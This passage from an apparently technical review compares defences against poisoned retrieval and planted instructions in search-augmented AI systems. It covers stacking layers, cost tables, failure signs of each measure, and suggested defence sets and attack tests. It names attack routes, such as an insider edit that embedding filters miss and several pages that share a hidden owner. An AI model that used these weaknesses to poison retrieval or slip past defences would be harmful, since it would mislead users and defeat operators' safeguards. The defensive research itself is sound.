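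Other studies have found layers that contribute little or do harm. In *RAGuard* (2026), a check on how the answer changes when a page is missing stopped every attack by itself. A specially trained retriever alone let through 7% of attacks, and adding it to the check improved the ranking of pages but could not reduce attacks further. In one test in *TRIS* (2026), adding a third layer to two others raised attack success from 3% to 9%, because the third layer sometimes removed honest pages. Some pairs, such as SDAG and RAGDefender, complement each other. SDAG works best against one false page and RAGDefender against several, and together they let through no more attacks than either did alone.

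An operator can find out how well defences work together only by testing the combination. *DefenseComposer* (2026) has a good design for this. Because order matters, 13 defences can form 19,045 different stacks of up to four, so the study selects 66 variants, including each defence alone. It compares full stacks with shorter versions on the same tasks and attacks. An operator with only three defences can test all eight on-and-off combinations and record which attacks each combination misses.

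Tests should also check that every layer is running. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), wrapping four defences around an agent's memory cut one of the defences off from the stored data, so it failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed. If it had failed silently, they might have reported the result as valid.

### What ten pages cost

The comparison of the main designs below assumes that each page has 500 tokens and the prompt and question have 300. It ignores the short answers passed between steps. A round is a step that has to wait for the one before it.

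| Design | Calls to a large model | Tokens read | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reading | 1 | 5,300 | 1 |
| Joint reading by three models, as in TriShieldRAG | 3 to 6 | 15,900 to 31,800 | 1 or 2 |
| Isolated answering with keyword aggregation | 11 | 8,300 | 2 |
| Isolated answers, 45 comparisons by a small model, then joint reading | 11 | Up to 13,300 | 3 |
| 45 comparisons of whole pages by a large model, then joint reading | 46 | 63,800 | 2 |

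The number of pairs among k pages is k(k − 1)/2, which gives 45 pairs for ten pages, 190 for twenty and 1,225 for fifty. Comparing whole pages therefore soon becomes impractical. Comparing short answers with a small model takes little compute, and it took only a third of a second in the ReliabilityRAG tests described earlier.

The delay depends on how many calls the service can run at once. Isolated answering takes about as long as two ordinary calls if the service makes all ten calls in parallel, and closer to eleven if it makes them one after another. This may partly explain why RobustRAG's measured delays range from barely longer than ordinary retrieval to about ten times as long.

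Faster checks can make different mistakes. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for words that strongly influence the model and recur across several pages. With Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 seconds for a check that queries a language model. It raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary clean searches and 39% of those where at least three honest pages supported the right answer. The second figure comes from only 17 sets of pages, but a service that used this check to delete pages could lose its best-supported answers. The method also needs access to the model's internals.

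### Choosing a set of measures

| Measure | What it addresses | Main assumption | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pages | Planted instructions, some promotional rewriting | Attack pages look different from honest ones | Little computation, some lost pages | Small changes in wording get a page through |
| Marking pages as data, with training | Planted instructions | Training covers the attacker's approach | Training, trouble with legitimate instructions | Success keeps rising with more attempts |
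| Restricted reader | Planted instructions | A short form can hold the answer | About 12 calls, lost detail | Removing an instruction changes the form |
| Isolated answering | A few bad pages of any kind | Most useful pages are honest, and one page can answer | About 11 calls | Many abstentions or narrow votes |
| Blocking attention between pages | Planted evidence | Few pages are false | One call, needs an open model | A second false page sharply raises success |
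| Contradiction checks | Planted evidence | Honest answers outnumber false ones | 45 comparisons plus isolated answers | The newest report keeps disappearing |
| Counting origins | Copied claims, promotional networks | The service can trace a claim | Data beyond the ten pages | Pages with identical figures get separate votes |
| Conflict-of-interest flags | Biased claims, promotional rewriting | The stake is visible | Research on each source | Flags fall mainly on sources that disclose |
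| Checking evidence against the exact question | True evidence for another question | The model notices the difference | A longer prompt or another call | Answers fit a neighbouring question |

No study has tested either of the following sets as a whole, so an operator should treat them as starting points.

The strongest protection for a closed company archive is control over who can add or change a document. The service should reject unsigned files, keep every earlier version and have a person approve changes to important figures. It should use a model trained to treat documents as data, but let users name a document whose steps they want the model to follow. If the assistant can send messages, software should control where private data may go.

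Joint reading is probably the better default there, because an archive often has one authoritative document on a subject, and several outdated copies could outweigh it in a vote. The most useful test simulates an insider who changes one number in an approved document. Mohanty and colleagues cite experiments in which such an edit left the document's embedding almost unchanged (similarity above 0.999), so a filter based on embeddings would miss it.

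Open web search needs more defences because the operator can't control who writes the pages. A sensible set would begin with a filter that removes very few honest pages and a model trained to ignore planted instructions. The service would then merge copies, trace important claims to their origins and name any source that profits from the answer. It would also tell the model to compare what each page supports with the exact question.

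For medical, financial and product questions with short answers, the service could also answer from each page separately and give each origin one vote. For open questions, it could read the remaining pages together and tell the user where independent sources disagree. The evaluator should attack these combined defences first with one forum post, then with several pages that share a hidden owner, and finally with true pages about a slightly different question. Each attack gets around a different part of the defences, so a test that used only the first could miss the weaknesses exposed by the other two.
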